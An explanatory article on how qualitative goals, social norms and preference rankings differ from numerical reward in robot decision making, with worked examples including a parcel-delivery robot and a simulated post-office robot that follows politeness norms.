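# Qualitative goals in robot decision making and how they differ from numerical reward

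## Reward, goal and norm defined

Robot decision making is the branch of robotics and artificial intelligence that deals with how a machine selects its next action. The machine needs a standard that separates better actions from worse ones. In most research on learning machines, a designer supplies this standard as a *reward function*, a rule that gives the agent (the robot, or the program that controls it) a number for each step, and the agent acts to maximize the expected total. Another tradition, with roots in logic and planning, uses *qualitative goals*, which are objectives stated as a condition, a direction or a ranking, without a number for how much they are worth. A robot that moves among people also needs *norms*, which are obligations, prohibitions and permissions such as "wait your turn" or "you may use the lift".

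The two approaches differ in how they handle trade-offs. A reward function that covers both speed and collisions sets an exchange rate between them, even if its designer never considered one, because it adds both into one total. Goals and norms can be specified without an exchange rate, though several methods called "qualitative" still need some numbers.

### Markov decision processes and return

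The usual model behind numerical reward is the Markov decision process (MDP). Stanford's *RL Basics*, a set of course notes on reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards), gives it as a tuple:

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \rho_0, \gamma, H)$$

For a robot that carries parcels through a railway station, a *state* describes everything that affects what happens next, including the robot's position, its battery charge and where people are standing. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of *actions*, such as rolling forward or stopping. The transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s, a)$ is the reward for taking that action in that state. $\rho_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $H$ is the number of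 steps. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If history matters, for instance who joined a queue first, the designer has to include it in the state.

A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards along one run, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

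$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ averages over the starting state, the random transitions and any randomness in the policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 the step after that. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. For example, one point per step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ points. With $\gamma = 1$ and a fixed number of steps, the return is simply the sum of the rewards.

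This picture fits some decisions very well. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, uses the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth, possibly rotten, egg on top of them. The outcomes are few, the preferences are obvious, and the cook can estimate the odds, so it is enough to give each outcome a *scalar utility*, a single real number, and calculate the better choice. Thomason contrasts this with scheduling a factory, where the scheduler should meet order dates, keep unfinished work low, use the machines fully and avoid disruption. Sales staff care most about the order dates and production managers about the machines, and he doubts that anyone can reconcile the four aims in one coherent utility function. The example shows that a programmer who chooses the weights for these aims may be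 taking sides in a dispute between people, though it doesn't prove that no coherent function exists.

### Three senses of "qualitative goal"

The simplest qualitative goal is a condition that holds or fails. In Thomason's example, an agent wants to get to the airport. It knows which actions are available, what each requires and what each brings about, and it searches for a sequence that leads from its current state to being at the airport. For the parcel robot, the condition might be "the parcel is in room 12". Every plan that ends with the parcel there satisfies the goal, whether it takes two minutes or ten, so the goal alone doesn't favor the faster plan. A goal with a clear end state like this is an *achievement goal*, and the robot drops it once the state holds. Temporal logic extends the idea to conditions on a whole course of events, such as never letting the battery run flat.

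Other goals are never completed. Ribino, Lodato and Infantino, in *Handling robot sociality*, use politeness as their example. A reception robot never finishes being polite, but pursues the goal until some condition suspends it or gives the robot reason to drop it. Ribino and colleagues reserve the term "qualitative goal" for this open-ended kind, which is narrower than the common usage. "Be polite" doesn't specify an action, so in their account social norms connect the goal to behavior. For example, the rule that everyone should queue at a ticket office turns values such as equality and respect for order into something a robot can do.

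A qualitative goal can also be a ranking of outcomes without magnitudes. Suppose a kitchen robot ranks a clean plate above a dirty one, and a dirty plate above a broken one. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 express that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. Now suppose the robot must choose between leaving the plate dirty and a clumsy wash that is equally likely to clean or break it. With values of 3, 2 and 1, both options have an expected value of 2. With 100, 2 and 1, washing has the higher expected value, 50.5 against 2. With 3, 2.9 and 1, leaving the plate dirty is better, at 2.9 against 2. The ranking is the same in all three cases, so it can't determine the choice by itself. Utility theorems give the conditions under which preferences among gambles determine such magnitudes.

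Even a complete ranking may be more than people have. Thomason points out that a moderately long menu and wine list allow over 400,000 combinations, and that it may be unrealistic to assume a diner has ranked them all, even though diners do manage to choose a meal.

### Norms, and what happens after a violation

A goal is what a robot is trying to bring about, while norms regulate how it may behave in the process, even when it would prefer to do something else. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community demand this of each other and comply. They write it as a tuple, $N := \langle S, C, A, D_f, P\rangle$, where $S$ is the community, $C$ the context, $A$ the action and $P$ the prevalence, or how widely people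 comply. $D_f$ combines a *deontic operator*, which marks the action as something one ought or ought not to do, with a force $f$ for how strongly people demand it.

*Deontic logic* is the logic of such operators. In *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken explain that its standard version takes obligation, $O$, as basic and defines the others in terms of it. An action is permitted if its omission isn't obligatory ($P\varphi \leftrightarrow \neg O\neg\varphi$), and prohibited if its omission is obligatory ($F\varphi \leftrightarrow O\neg\varphi$). The usual interpretation appeals to ideal worlds, in which everything goes as it should. What is obligatory happens in all of these worlds, and what is permitted happens in at least one. Obligation resembles necessity in many ways, but whatever is necessary is true, whereas people do fail to meet obligations.

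Most norms have a *condition*. For example, a hospital robot should be quiet when it is in a patient's room. Logicians write a conditional obligation as $O(\varphi/\psi)$, "it ought to be that $\varphi$, given $\psi$". Such obligations allow *exceptions*, so adding a fact to the condition can cancel them. In McNamara and Prakken's example, I should let you use my salt shaker if you ask, but not if you ask and I know that it contains poison. Likewise, the hospital robot has to speak when the patient asks it a question.

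There is some evidence that whether a human norm applies depends heavily on conditions such as the setting. Malle and colleagues showed 80 online participants pictures of settings such as a library and a beach, and gave them up to a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. Of the 80 most widely shared prescriptions (ten for each of eight settings), 70 came up in only one setting, as did 37 of the 80 most widely shared prohibitions. Free listing probably exaggerates how much norms differ between settings, since people write down what comes to mind first and leave out much that they would agree with. When another 100 participants judged ready-made lists, they accepted roughly half of the prescriptions that the researchers had borrowed from other settings.

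A *contrary-to-duty obligation* applies because someone has violated another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives the example "If you have hurt your friend, you should apologise to her", and the robot's version is to apologise after bumping into someone. These duties are hard to formalise. In a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, Jones ought to go to the aid of his neighbours, and it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. The story sounds consistent, but its most literal translation into the standard logic is not. With $g$ for going and $t$ for telling, that translation is $Og$, $O(g \rightarrow t)$, $\neg g \rightarrow O\neg t$ and $\neg g$. The first two formulas imply $Ot$ and the last two imply $O\neg t$, so Jones both ought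 to tell them and ought not to, which the logic does not allow.

One repair that McNamara and Prakken describe, which goes back to Bengt Hansson and David Lewis, ranks possible worlds from better to worse. $O(\varphi/\psi)$ is true when $\varphi$ holds in all the best worlds where $\psi$ holds. For the robot, worlds without a bump might rank highest, followed by worlds with a bump and an apology, then worlds with a bump and no apology. The best worlds overall contain no bump, so the robot ought not to bump anyone. The best worlds among those with a bump contain an apology, so given a bump it ought to apologise. Both duties follow from one ranking, without magnitudes. However, under this interpretation, the duty to apologise given a bump and the fact of a bump do not together imply an unconditional duty to apologise. A robot that used it would have to look up its duties afresh with its current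 situation as the condition.

Contrary-to-duty obligations also show why a norm differs from a *hard constraint*, which removes actions from the robot's options instead of leaving them available and classing them as wrong. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, argue that norms are soft constraints, because some agents will break them and the system has to respond, for instance with sanctions. They cite an older complaint by John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa that designers tend to rule out illegal behaviour by specification, and so never specify what should happen when it occurs anyway. If a crowd surges at the parcel robot from both sides, for example, the robot may touch someone whether it moves or stands still. A planner with a hard constraint against touching people would then find no admissible plan, while a robot with norms could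 still prefer a brush to a shove, and apologise. Boella and colleagues also observe that permissions fit the idea of a constraint even less well, since a permission excludes nothing.

Norms can also have numerical weights. Malle and colleagues let deontic force run from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription, and they suggest treating "be efficient" as one more norm, with a force of perhaps 0.3. The robot then reaches its goal in the way that minimizes the total force of the norms it violates. A strong prescription can therefore override a moderate prohibition, as when a lie would save someone's life. Only violations count, because if compliance earned points, the robot could keep collecting them for every object it didn't crash into. The norms are explicit and a person can inspect them, but their weights still let one be traded off against another. In 2020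 the proposal was only a sketch and had not been fully tested.

### One delivery, decided two ways

This invented example shows how the two approaches can disagree. A robot has to carry a parcel across a station hall. It loses 1 point per second and 5 points per person it bumps, without discounting. All three available routes deliver the parcel.

| Route | Seconds | People bumped | Total at 5 points per bump | Total at 9 points per bump |
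|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way round | 20 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Shortcut through the queue | 12 | 1 | −17 | −21 |
| Clumsier shortcut | 15 | 1 | −20 | −24 |

The shortcut through the queue saves 8 seconds but causes one bump. At a penalty of 5 points per bump, the shortcut scores 3 points higher than the long way, so the reward agent takes it. If the designer raises the penalty to 9, the long way scores 1 point higher, even though the hall and the people in it are the same. The decision depends entirely on whether the penalty is above or below 8, and few designers could say why a bump should count as 5 seconds of delay and not 9.

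Suppose the robot now has the goal "deliver the parcel" and, ranked above it, the norm "do not bump people". The robot goes the long way because that satisfies both, while each shortcut breaks the norm. This choice involves no penalty that has to be adjusted.

The same three routes illustrate two kinds of order. A *preorder* is a relation "at least as good as" in which every item is at least as good as itself, and if $x$ is at least as good as $y$ and $y$ is at least as good as $z$, then $x$ is at least as good as $z$. It allows ties and pairs that can't be compared. Suppose one route counts as at least as good as another only if it is no slower and bumps no more people. The shortcut through the queue then beats the clumsier shortcut. The long way can't be compared with either, because it bumps fewer people but is slower. A fourth route that also took 12 seconds and bumped one person would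 tie with the shortcut through the queue.

A *lexicographic order* ranks the criteria and uses a lower one only when all higher ones tie, much as words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only when their first letters match. If bumps rank above seconds, the long way is best, followed by the shortcut through the queue and then the clumsier shortcut. If seconds rank above bumps, the long way is last. The method still counts seconds and bumps, but it has no rate for converting one into the other.

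With no rate for trading time against bumps, the lexicographic robot would still go round even if the shortcut saved 8 hours instead of 8 seconds. If building work closed the long way, it would stand still with the parcel, since standing still bumps nobody and the norm outranks the delivery. An order of priorities can therefore be as hard to defend as a weight. In this small example, a reward agent with any penalty above 8 picks the same route as the robot with the ranked norm. Theorems on reward address how far such imitation can go.

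### Whose standard the reward contains

A single total also doesn't show where its parts came from. Malle and colleagues complain that a reward function "without further differentiation" can't distinguish other people's personal preferences from the norms of a community. Taking milk in coffee is a widespread preference, but queueing for the coffee is a norm because people demand it of one another. A robot that earned 2 points for bringing milk and 2 points for queueing would treat them alike. This would do little harm until a customer wanted something different. A new customer may well take the coffee black, and the robot should adapt. But if the same customer asks the robot to push in, the customer's wishes don't settle whether it should.

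*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) similarly treats learning a community's norms as a separate research programme from learning what someone prefers, because preferences belong to individuals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts reward-based methods for narrow systems, where one function can summarise the relevant values. For other systems, it recommends criteria specific to the system's task and role.

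The complaint is about reward that combines different considerations without distinguishing them, but a designer can keep them separate. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) uses one reward for the task and another for how well an action fits social norms. *HAVA* (2025) separates written safety and legal rules from social norms learned from human behaviour, and makes the agent break the social norm when the two conflict.

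The reward $r(s, a)$ attaches to actions as well as states, so a designer can reward a robot directly for delivering a message politely instead of bluntly. Malle and colleagues therefore seem to me to overstate their case when they call a robot that runs on a plain MDP the ultimate selfish agent, for which the end justifies the means. Their reason is that its actions derive their value entirely from the states they lead to. They also raise a harder problem, which is how to choose the size of the reward. Saved time and energy are easy to measure, while the value of a courtesy shifts with the situation and over time. They propose asking members of the community how they balance efficiency against manners. Both would still be measured on a common scale, but the people who have to live with the robot would decide how much each counts.

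## A social robot that pursues politeness at the post office

Software engineers had to deal with goals like politeness before roboticists did. A client who orders a meeting scheduler can check whether it schedules meetings, but may also want it to be easy to maintain. Mylopoulos (2006) notes that such qualities usually have no agreed definition and often contradict one another. In 1992 John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon proposed a way to treat these qualities as goals, which engineers now call *softgoals*. A softgoal has no clear-cut test of success, so a design can only *satisfice* it, Herbert Simon's word for meeting a goal well enough.

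In 2018, Ribino and colleagues gave a qualitative goal to a simulated Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot has to send a packet from a post office for its owner and be social while it does so. Ribino and colleagues define a qualitative goal as one without clear-cut criteria for satisfaction, which is almost the definition of a softgoal. They draw the robot's goals in the notation from *The Tropos Software Engineering Methodology*, Morandini, Dalpiaz and colleagues' guide to designing software around the goals of the people and programs involved.

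### Softgoals and contribution links

In *Tropos*, Bresciani, Perini and colleagues demonstrate the method on a website for cultural information in the Italian province of Trentino. For a citizen, "get cultural information" is a hard goal, meaning it has a clear test. The designers split it into two alternatives, visiting cultural institutions or visiting cultural websites. For a tourist, "enjoy visit" is a softgoal. Planning the visit helps but doesn't guarantee enjoyment, so the designers connect the two with a positive *contribution link*. A negative link marks something that hinders a goal.

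Giorgini, Mylopoulos and colleagues (2002), in *Reasoning with Goal Models*, showed how a computer can calculate with such diagrams. Every goal gets two labels, one for the evidence that it is satisfied and one for the evidence that it is denied. Each label is *full*, *partial* or *none*. A person labels some goals, and the program passes the labels along the links. A goal that needs all of its subgoals gets the weakest of their satisfaction labels, and a goal that needs only one gets the strongest. A positive contribution link passes on partial evidence at most, while a negative one turns evidence for one goal into partial evidence against another. The program repeats this until no label changes, and it always stops because labels can only go up.

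Suppose "apologise" has a positive link to "be social" and "bump into someone" has a negative one. After a bump and an apology, there is partial evidence that the robot has been social and partial evidence that it hasn't. Giorgini and colleagues call this a weak conflict (in a strong conflict, both labels are full). Further apologies wouldn't change the result, because a goal takes the strongest label that reaches it instead of adding labels together.

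These labels can't show whether the apology makes up for the bump. Giorgini and colleagues therefore built a second version, in which evidence runs from 0 to 1 and each contribution link has a weight, and tried both versions on a fictitious model of General Motors' business goals. In one run, the qualitative version found partial evidence both for and against the top goal, a higher return on investment, and they concede that "there was nothing else to say about this contradiction". The numerical version gave 0.8 for and 0.4 against. These numbers are more informative only if the weights are right, and Giorgini and colleagues had simply assigned the weights, such as 0.8 for the effect of car quality on customer loyalty.

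Numbers also returned to this tradition through work on uncertainty. In *Modeling and Reasoning about Uncertainty in Goal Models*, Liaskos, Khan and Mylopoulos object that methods for finding the best alternative often assume every task succeeds, and they use decision theory to allow for failure.

Sebastiani, Giorgini and Mylopoulos also point out that passing labels along the links works only forward, from lower goals to higher ones, and involves no search. A robot choosing an action has to work backward, from the goal it should promote to the things it could do. It also needs the goal in memory while it runs, whereas designers often use goal diagrams only at the planning stage. Morandini argues for keeping goals as explicit objects in the running system, so that it can act on them and monitor whether it meets them. Ribino and colleagues did this with a goal that has no clear test for whether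 it has been met, so they had to decide what acting on it would mean.

### What the robot stores

The robot keeps a list of facts that currently hold, which Ribino and colleagues call the state of the world. Anything not on the list counts as false. Each simulation starts with two facts, that the robot wants to send a packet and that it wants to be social, though "want" is only a label. These correspond to a distinction Ribino and colleagues take from social psychology, between being useful to others and being likeable. Completing the errand is supposed to make the robot useful, and following social norms is supposed to make it likeable.

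The steps of the errand are achievement goals, each with three parts:

$$\langle \text{trigger},\ \text{final state},\ \text{failure condition} \rangle$$

An achievement goal is active while its trigger holds and its final state hasn't been reached. For example, "be at the post office" is active while the robot has the goal of sending the packet and isn't there yet. The robot drops an achievement goal if its failure condition becomes true.

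A qualitative goal has no final state, and its four parts are:

$$\langle \text{trigger},\ \text{state to head toward},\ \text{suspending condition},\ \text{failure condition} \rangle$$

In the post office program, the trigger is that the robot wants to be social, and the failure condition is that it no longer wants to. The suspending condition is empty.

Ribino and colleagues write that the robot gets closer and closer to the state it is heading toward, but they don't define a measure of closeness. "Be social" is only a label in the program, and no rule derives it from the robot's behavior or people's reactions. The goal diagram contains contribution links, including a positive one from complying with social norms to being social, but the algorithms never pass labels along them. The robot therefore can't determine whether it has been more social today than yesterday, or which of two actions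 would be more social.

The definition also seems to contain a mistake. A qualitative goal is active only when its trigger holds and its suspending condition, its failure condition and a term written $mc$ do not. The paper doesn't explain $mc$, which isn't one of the four parts and may be left over from an earlier draft. If it meant something like "the robot is already polite enough", it would matter a lot, because the goal would then have a stopping point after all.

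Each of the social norms that turn this goal into behaviour has five parts:

$$\langle \text{position},\ \text{value served},\ \text{regulated behaviour},\ \text{condition},\ \text{desirability operator} \rangle$$

The position is the social role that the norm applies to, such as a customer or a clerk. The *desirability operator* is Desirable, Undesirable or Indifferent. A Desirable behaviour should be true in a later state of the world, an Undesirable one should be false, and an Indifferent one can be either. No behaviour can be both Desirable and Undesirable. The operators have no degrees, unlike the deontic force of Malle and colleagues.

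The program contains three norms. All of them apply to anyone, serve the value "be social" and use the operator Desirable.

| Norm | Condition | Regulated behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | There is a person | Greet |
| N2 | The robot has bumped into a person | Say sorry |
| N3 | There is an old person and the robot is sitting | Stand up |

Even rules this short lose some of their meaning when written as code. Ribino and colleagues describe the seat norm as applying when an elderly person is standing. N3 doesn't check whether the person is standing, so the robot would also get up for someone who already has a chair. If a person declined the seat and the robot sat back down, the condition would be met again and the robot would have to get up again.

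### How a norm becomes an action

The first of the two algorithms decides what the robot should do about its norms. For each active qualitative goal, it goes through these steps:

1. It collects the norms that serve the goal's value and whose conditions currently hold.
2. If there is one such norm, it turns the norm into a final state. A Desirable greeting becomes "the robot has greeted", and an Undesirable one becomes "the robot has not greeted".
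3. If there are several, it joins their final states with "and".
4. It creates a temporary achievement goal with this final state, pursues it and updates the list of facts.

The robot therefore pursues "be social" indirectly, through a series of ordinary goals with clear end states. The qualitative goal determines which norms can produce these goals. Politeness needs no numerical value because the robot doesn't compare courtesies with one another or with the errand. When a norm applies, the robot complies, even if it loses its place in the queue.

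This simplicity becomes a problem when norms conflict. If someone adds a norm that it is Undesirable to greet a person who is on the phone, both this norm and N1 apply when the robot meets such a person. The third step then produces the final state "the robot has greeted and has not greeted", which is impossible, so the robot can't achieve the goal. A programmer could recognize the error from the rule that nothing is both Desirable and Undesirable, but the algorithm doesn't check for it. The algorithm also lacks priorities of the kind that some self-driving cars use to decide which rule to follow when two conflict. A programmer could limit N1 to people who aren't on the phone. That works for a handful of norms, but each new norm might require changes to the conditions of several old ones.

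If the conflicting norms serve different values, there isn't even a contradiction to detect. A robot with the goals "be kind" and "be honest" would pursue them one after the other. Kindness might require it to praise a drawing, and honesty might require it to withdraw the praise. Whichever goal came second on the list would determine the outcome.

Prohibitions cause a less obvious problem. The program has a norm about apologising for a bump but none against bumping, so it contains the contrary-to-duty obligation without the obligation it depends on. Adding a norm that bumping into people is Undesirable would not prevent bumps. The algorithm would turn the norm into an achievement goal with the final state "the robot has not bumped into anyone". An achievement goal is active only while its final state is false, so this one would stay inactive until the first bump. N2 would then apply as well,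 and the robot would have to reach a state in which it has said sorry and has not bumped into anyone, which is impossible as long as the bump remains on its list of facts.

The system may handle prohibitions better than the published algorithm. Ribino and Lodato, in a short article about the same project, write that the robot can add desirable actions to its plan and delete undesirable ones. Deleting an action in advance would prevent a violation, at least if the action is a distinct step such as "push past the queue". A bump is usually a side effect of moving, so the plan has no separate step to delete.

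Ribino and Lodato later applied norms to more general systems in *A Norm Compliance Approach for Open and Goal-Directed Intelligent Systems* (2019). Their norms apply to a system's goals and affect its actions through them, which they say makes the system more flexible. For example, a norm requiring that a person receive an apology would let a robot speak, bow or show a message on a screen, whereas a norm requiring the action "say sorry" would fix the method. The paper also adds mechanisms for recovering from exceptional situations that a change in the norms might cause. This makes the approach better suited to places where rules change, but the case study is about business organisations, so we can't tell from it how well a robot would handle two conflicting courtesies.

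### A bump, an apology and a seat

Ribino and colleagues simulated a robot that starts with a plan to go to the post office, sit down, wait, stand up when its turn comes and talk to the clerk. They ran four scenarios. In the first, the robot completes its errand without interruption. In the second, it bumps into someone, and in the third, an older person arrives while the robot is sitting down. The fourth combines both events.

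| What happens | Norm that applies | What the robot does | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot bumps into a person on the way | N2 | Says sorry, then continues | "Not at all" |
| It sees a free chair | None | Sits down, as planned | None |
| An older person arrives | N3 | Stands up and waits on its feet | "Thanks" |
| Its turn comes | None | Talks to the clerk | None |

The apology adds a step to the plan, while giving up the seat moves an existing one. Nobody had to write a separate plan for a visit with both a bump and an older customer. According to Ribino and Lodato, this works because the software has three layers. The top layer represents goals and norms in AgentSpeak, a language for BDI agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The middle layer, written in Jason, selects tasks, and Python modules in the bottom layer carry them out.

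Ribino and colleagues stress that they don't implement if-then rules, which is hard to accept as it stands because N2 is little more than the rule "if you have bumped into someone, say sorry". But their design does differ from a plain list of rules. A norm specifies a result and leaves the planner to find a way of reaching it. Each norm is also tied to a value, so a single change to the qualitative goal can turn a whole group of norms on or off. However, the goal stays on throughout all four scenarios, so the robot would have behaved identically if a programmer had replaced the goal with a yes-or-no setting.

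The scenarios test only part of what the definitions cover. The robot never greets anyone, even though N1 applies whenever there is a person. Ribino and colleagues describe the first scenario as one in which no norm applies, yet it ends in a conversation with the clerk. N1 was probably not triggered because the robot didn't perceive people for itself. The researchers reported events to it through a graphical interface, and apparently nobody reported the clerk. If the robot had recognised an older person as a person, it would have had to combine N1 and N3. But no scenario has two norms in force at once, so none of the published runs uses the step that joins norms.

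The paper also does not specify how long a fact stays on the list. If "has said sorry" stayed there, the robot would treat its next bump as already apologised for. A second bump in the same scenario would have shown whether the program handles this.

No people took part either, although other studies have tested norm-aware robots with human participants. The four runs were worth doing because they show that the software can revise a plan when one norm applies, but without participants they can't show that the robot is more likeable.

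### When people don't say thank you

So far the robot's politeness has been unconditional. Ribino and colleagues wanted it to depend on other people, because they follow an account of social norms by the philosophers Cristina Bicchieri and Ryan Muldoon. On this account, people's willingness to conform depends on whether others conform and expect them to do the same. For instance, if almost everyone in a class uses a phone, students become less willing to follow the norm against phones.

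They represent this with *expectations*, each consisting of a norm and an expected state, sometimes with a deadline. An expectation arises once the robot has done what the norm regulates. For example, the robot expects a greeting after greeting someone and thanks after helping someone.

The second algorithm checks these expectations. If the deadline passes without the expected reply, it subtracts 1 from a counter that belongs to the qualitative goal. When the counter reaches 0, the algorithm makes the goal's failure condition true, and the robot drops the goal along with all the norms that serve it. In an example from Ribino and colleagues, a robot that has received too few greetings and thanks may stop saying sorry when it bumps into people.

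The method requires someone to choose two numbers, the deadline and the starting value of the counter, and the paper gives no value for either. The choice is as arbitrary as the size of the penalty for a bump in a reward function. But it determines how much rudeness the robot will tolerate before it stops being courteous at all, rather than how many seconds of delay courtesy is worth.

The counter also never goes back up, because a friendly reply doesn't restore a point. Even a robot among polite people will therefore reach 0 if it works for long enough. Suppose the counter starts at 3 and people fail to reply to one courtesy in a hundred. The robot will then give up after 300 courtesies on average, of which 297 got a proper answer. After that, nothing in the algorithm makes it try to be social again. The paper says elsewhere that the robot "suspends" its interest, which suggests a temporary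 stop, but the program sets the failure condition and leaves the suspending condition empty.

A mechanism of this kind could make sense for greetings. If nobody at a particular post office returns them, a robot that greets every customer is probably a nuisance and should stop. The same reasoning doesn't extend to apologies, because the robot owes one to anyone it hits, whether or not the previous three customers said thank you. The missing replies might not even be rude. A customer may be deaf, wearing headphones, or unsure whether to thank a robot.

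Programmers could fix much of this by giving each norm its own counter, letting friendly replies raise the counter again, and exempting norms that protect people from harm or insult. Ribino and colleagues describe the role they give to expectations as simple and plan more complex evaluations. Their four scenarios don't help in choosing among these fixes, because the simulated people always reply politely and the counter never changes.

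### Should a robot follow social norms at all?

A robot with perfectly consistent norms might still follow bad ones. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (Coggins and Steinert, 2023) argues that many researchers treat norms as if they represented good behaviour, when norms are patterns that people follow because others expect them to. For example, people once widely supported racial segregation and the norms that upheld it.

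Several of their troubles concern who chooses the norms. Designers tend to pick the customs of their own group, which Coggins and Steinert call norm bias. They imagine a receptionist robot in western Europe that politely asks visitors to uncover their faces, which offends some Muslim women. If a small group of experts decides what is good for everyone else, their choices may be paternalistic, such as making a robot ignore any command that contains a swear word. Letting users vote avoids this but can lead to a tyranny of the majority, in which 51 per cent impose a norm on the other 49.

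Asking people what they want has problems of its own. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members of a group privately dislike a norm but follow it because they think the others support it. Coggins and Steinert cite research on students who joined in binge drinking for this reason. People may also openly reject a norm but keep following it out of habit, which Coggins and Steinert call a path of least resistance. For example, staff who believe in equality might still recommend a male voice for a robot that gives orders.

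The remaining two problems concern changes in norms. Norms go out of date, sometimes within weeks, as shaking hands did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Robots can also change norms. Some researchers have reported that people who regularly give curt commands to voice assistants start to sound rude when talking to other people.

The post office robot avoids some of these criticisms because it doesn't enforce anything. It gives up its own seat and doesn't make anyone else give up theirs, so the charge of paternalism has little force. The charge of norm bias does apply, because the program treats "greet" as a single task even though customs differ. Coggins and Steinert point out that the Dutch often greet friends of a different gender with three kisses, while the British shake hands.

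Expectations let the robot drop an outdated norm, because it abandons a value when people stop responding to it. But the counter can't distinguish a few rude customers from a custom that is disappearing. Coggins and Steinert think any robot that updates its norms will have this difficulty, because the first people to give up a norm look like people who are breaking it. A robot will copy bad manners if it reacts too quickly and prolong an old custom if it reacts too slowly. Replies are also weak evidence of what people value. A customer who says "Thanks" may find the custom of thanking machines tiresome, but the robot would still record a satisfied expectation. If the robot did stop apologising, customers might conclude that nobody needs to apologise at the post office.

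Coggins and Steinert don't want researchers to give up on norm-compliant robots. They recommend that designers keep norms up to date, include marginalised groups in the design process, and ask people whether they really endorse a norm or only comply with it. Explicit norms make this easier. An older customer who finds N3 condescending could ask for that one line to be removed, which wouldn't affect the apology for bumps. Each norm also includes the value it is supposed to serve, so people can argue about whether it does. The program can't check this itself, because it contains no definition of "be social" against which to test N3.

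## Goals derived from a ranking of outcomes

The post office robot received its goals from a programmer and had no way of working out a better one. An agent that can rank the ways things could turn out can also derive its own goals. It can look for the best outcome that its situation allows, adopt that as its goal, and replace the goal when the situation changes. Boutilier's *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals* (1993) develops this idea with an agent deciding whether to take its umbrella. The paper responds in part to an earlier theory of how goals relate to preferences.

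### Goals as preferences, other things equal

In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) argue that goals alone are too weak a basis for choosing actions. A goal doesn't distinguish among the plans that achieve it, and it gives no guidance if no plan does. Their example is a hungry monkey, a stock character in planning research, whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey might get many bananas or few, slip on a peel along the way, or win the state lottery ten years later. If it considers only whether it will have bananas, it may choose a plan that turns out badly in every other respect, and an observer who judged it by its goal could not fault the choice.

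It doesn't help to say that every outcome with bananas is better than every outcome without them, because a monkey might reasonably prefer the lottery. Wellman and Doyle instead read "goal $\gamma$" as "$\gamma$ is preferred to not-$\gamma$, other things equal". Suppose a list of attributes describes each outcome, and $x$ stands for the values of all the attributes apart from $\gamma$. Then $\gamma$ is a goal if

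$$(\gamma, x) \succsim (\neg\gamma, x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ that is possible with both,}$$

where $\succsim$ means "at least as good as". A monkey with bananas and a sprained ankle is compared only with a monkey that has a sprained ankle and no bananas. The definition needs an ordering of outcomes but no numerical utilities.

A set of goals produces a partial ranking of outcomes. One outcome is at least as good as another if it satisfies every goal that the other satisfies and the two agree on everything the goals don't cover. If each satisfies a goal that the other misses, the goals don't rank them. A designer who wants a unique choice every time has to add information, such as the relative strength of the competing goals.

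This reading justifies some common planning techniques and not others. If $\gamma$ is a goal, then for any other proposition $\gamma'$ there is a way of describing the outcomes on which "$\gamma$ and $\gamma'$" is also a goal, and likewise "$\gamma$ or $\gamma'$". But $\gamma$ need not be a goal just because one of these compounds is, although planners routinely assume it is when they split a compound goal into parts and pursue each part separately. For example, a household robot's goal might be that the front door is open and a guest is standing at it. A planner could split this into two subgoals and open the door first, which makes things worse if the guest never comes. Because an open door with no guest is worse than a closed one, "the door is open" isn't a goal, other things equal.

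Whether something is a goal can depend on how a designer describes the outcomes. In Wellman and Doyle's example, a person prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not to wear one otherwise. With the attributes "raincoat" and "out in the rain", wearing a raincoat isn't a goal, because the preference reverses when the person isn't in the rain. The designer could instead replace "out in the rain" with two odd attributes, "raincoat and not in the rain" and "no raincoat and not in the rain". When the person isn't in the rain, putting the coat on changes both of these, so no two outcomes differ only in the coat. When the person is in the rain, both are false with or without the coat. Only rainy outcomes can then be compared, so wearing a raincoat becomes a goal, although the person's preferences haven't changed. Wellman and Doyle suggest looking for a more fundamental goal, such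 as being dry, or stating the goal only for rainy outcomes.

They want planners to keep using goals. A program can easily check whether it has reached a goal, and a goal narrows the search for a plan. Maximizing expected utility can take far more computation. They treat goals as a useful approximation to preferences, and their definition lets a designer check when the approximation is sound.

### Why a near miss may earn nothing

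One obvious remedy for unachievable goals is partial credit. Peter Haddawy and Steve Hanks proposed this for goals with deadlines, so that an agent that couldn't finish on time would get some utility for coming close. Boutilier objects that goals often don't work this way. Narrowly missing a deadline can be worse than ignoring the task, and an agent that can't satisfy one part of a goal sometimes shouldn't attempt the rest.

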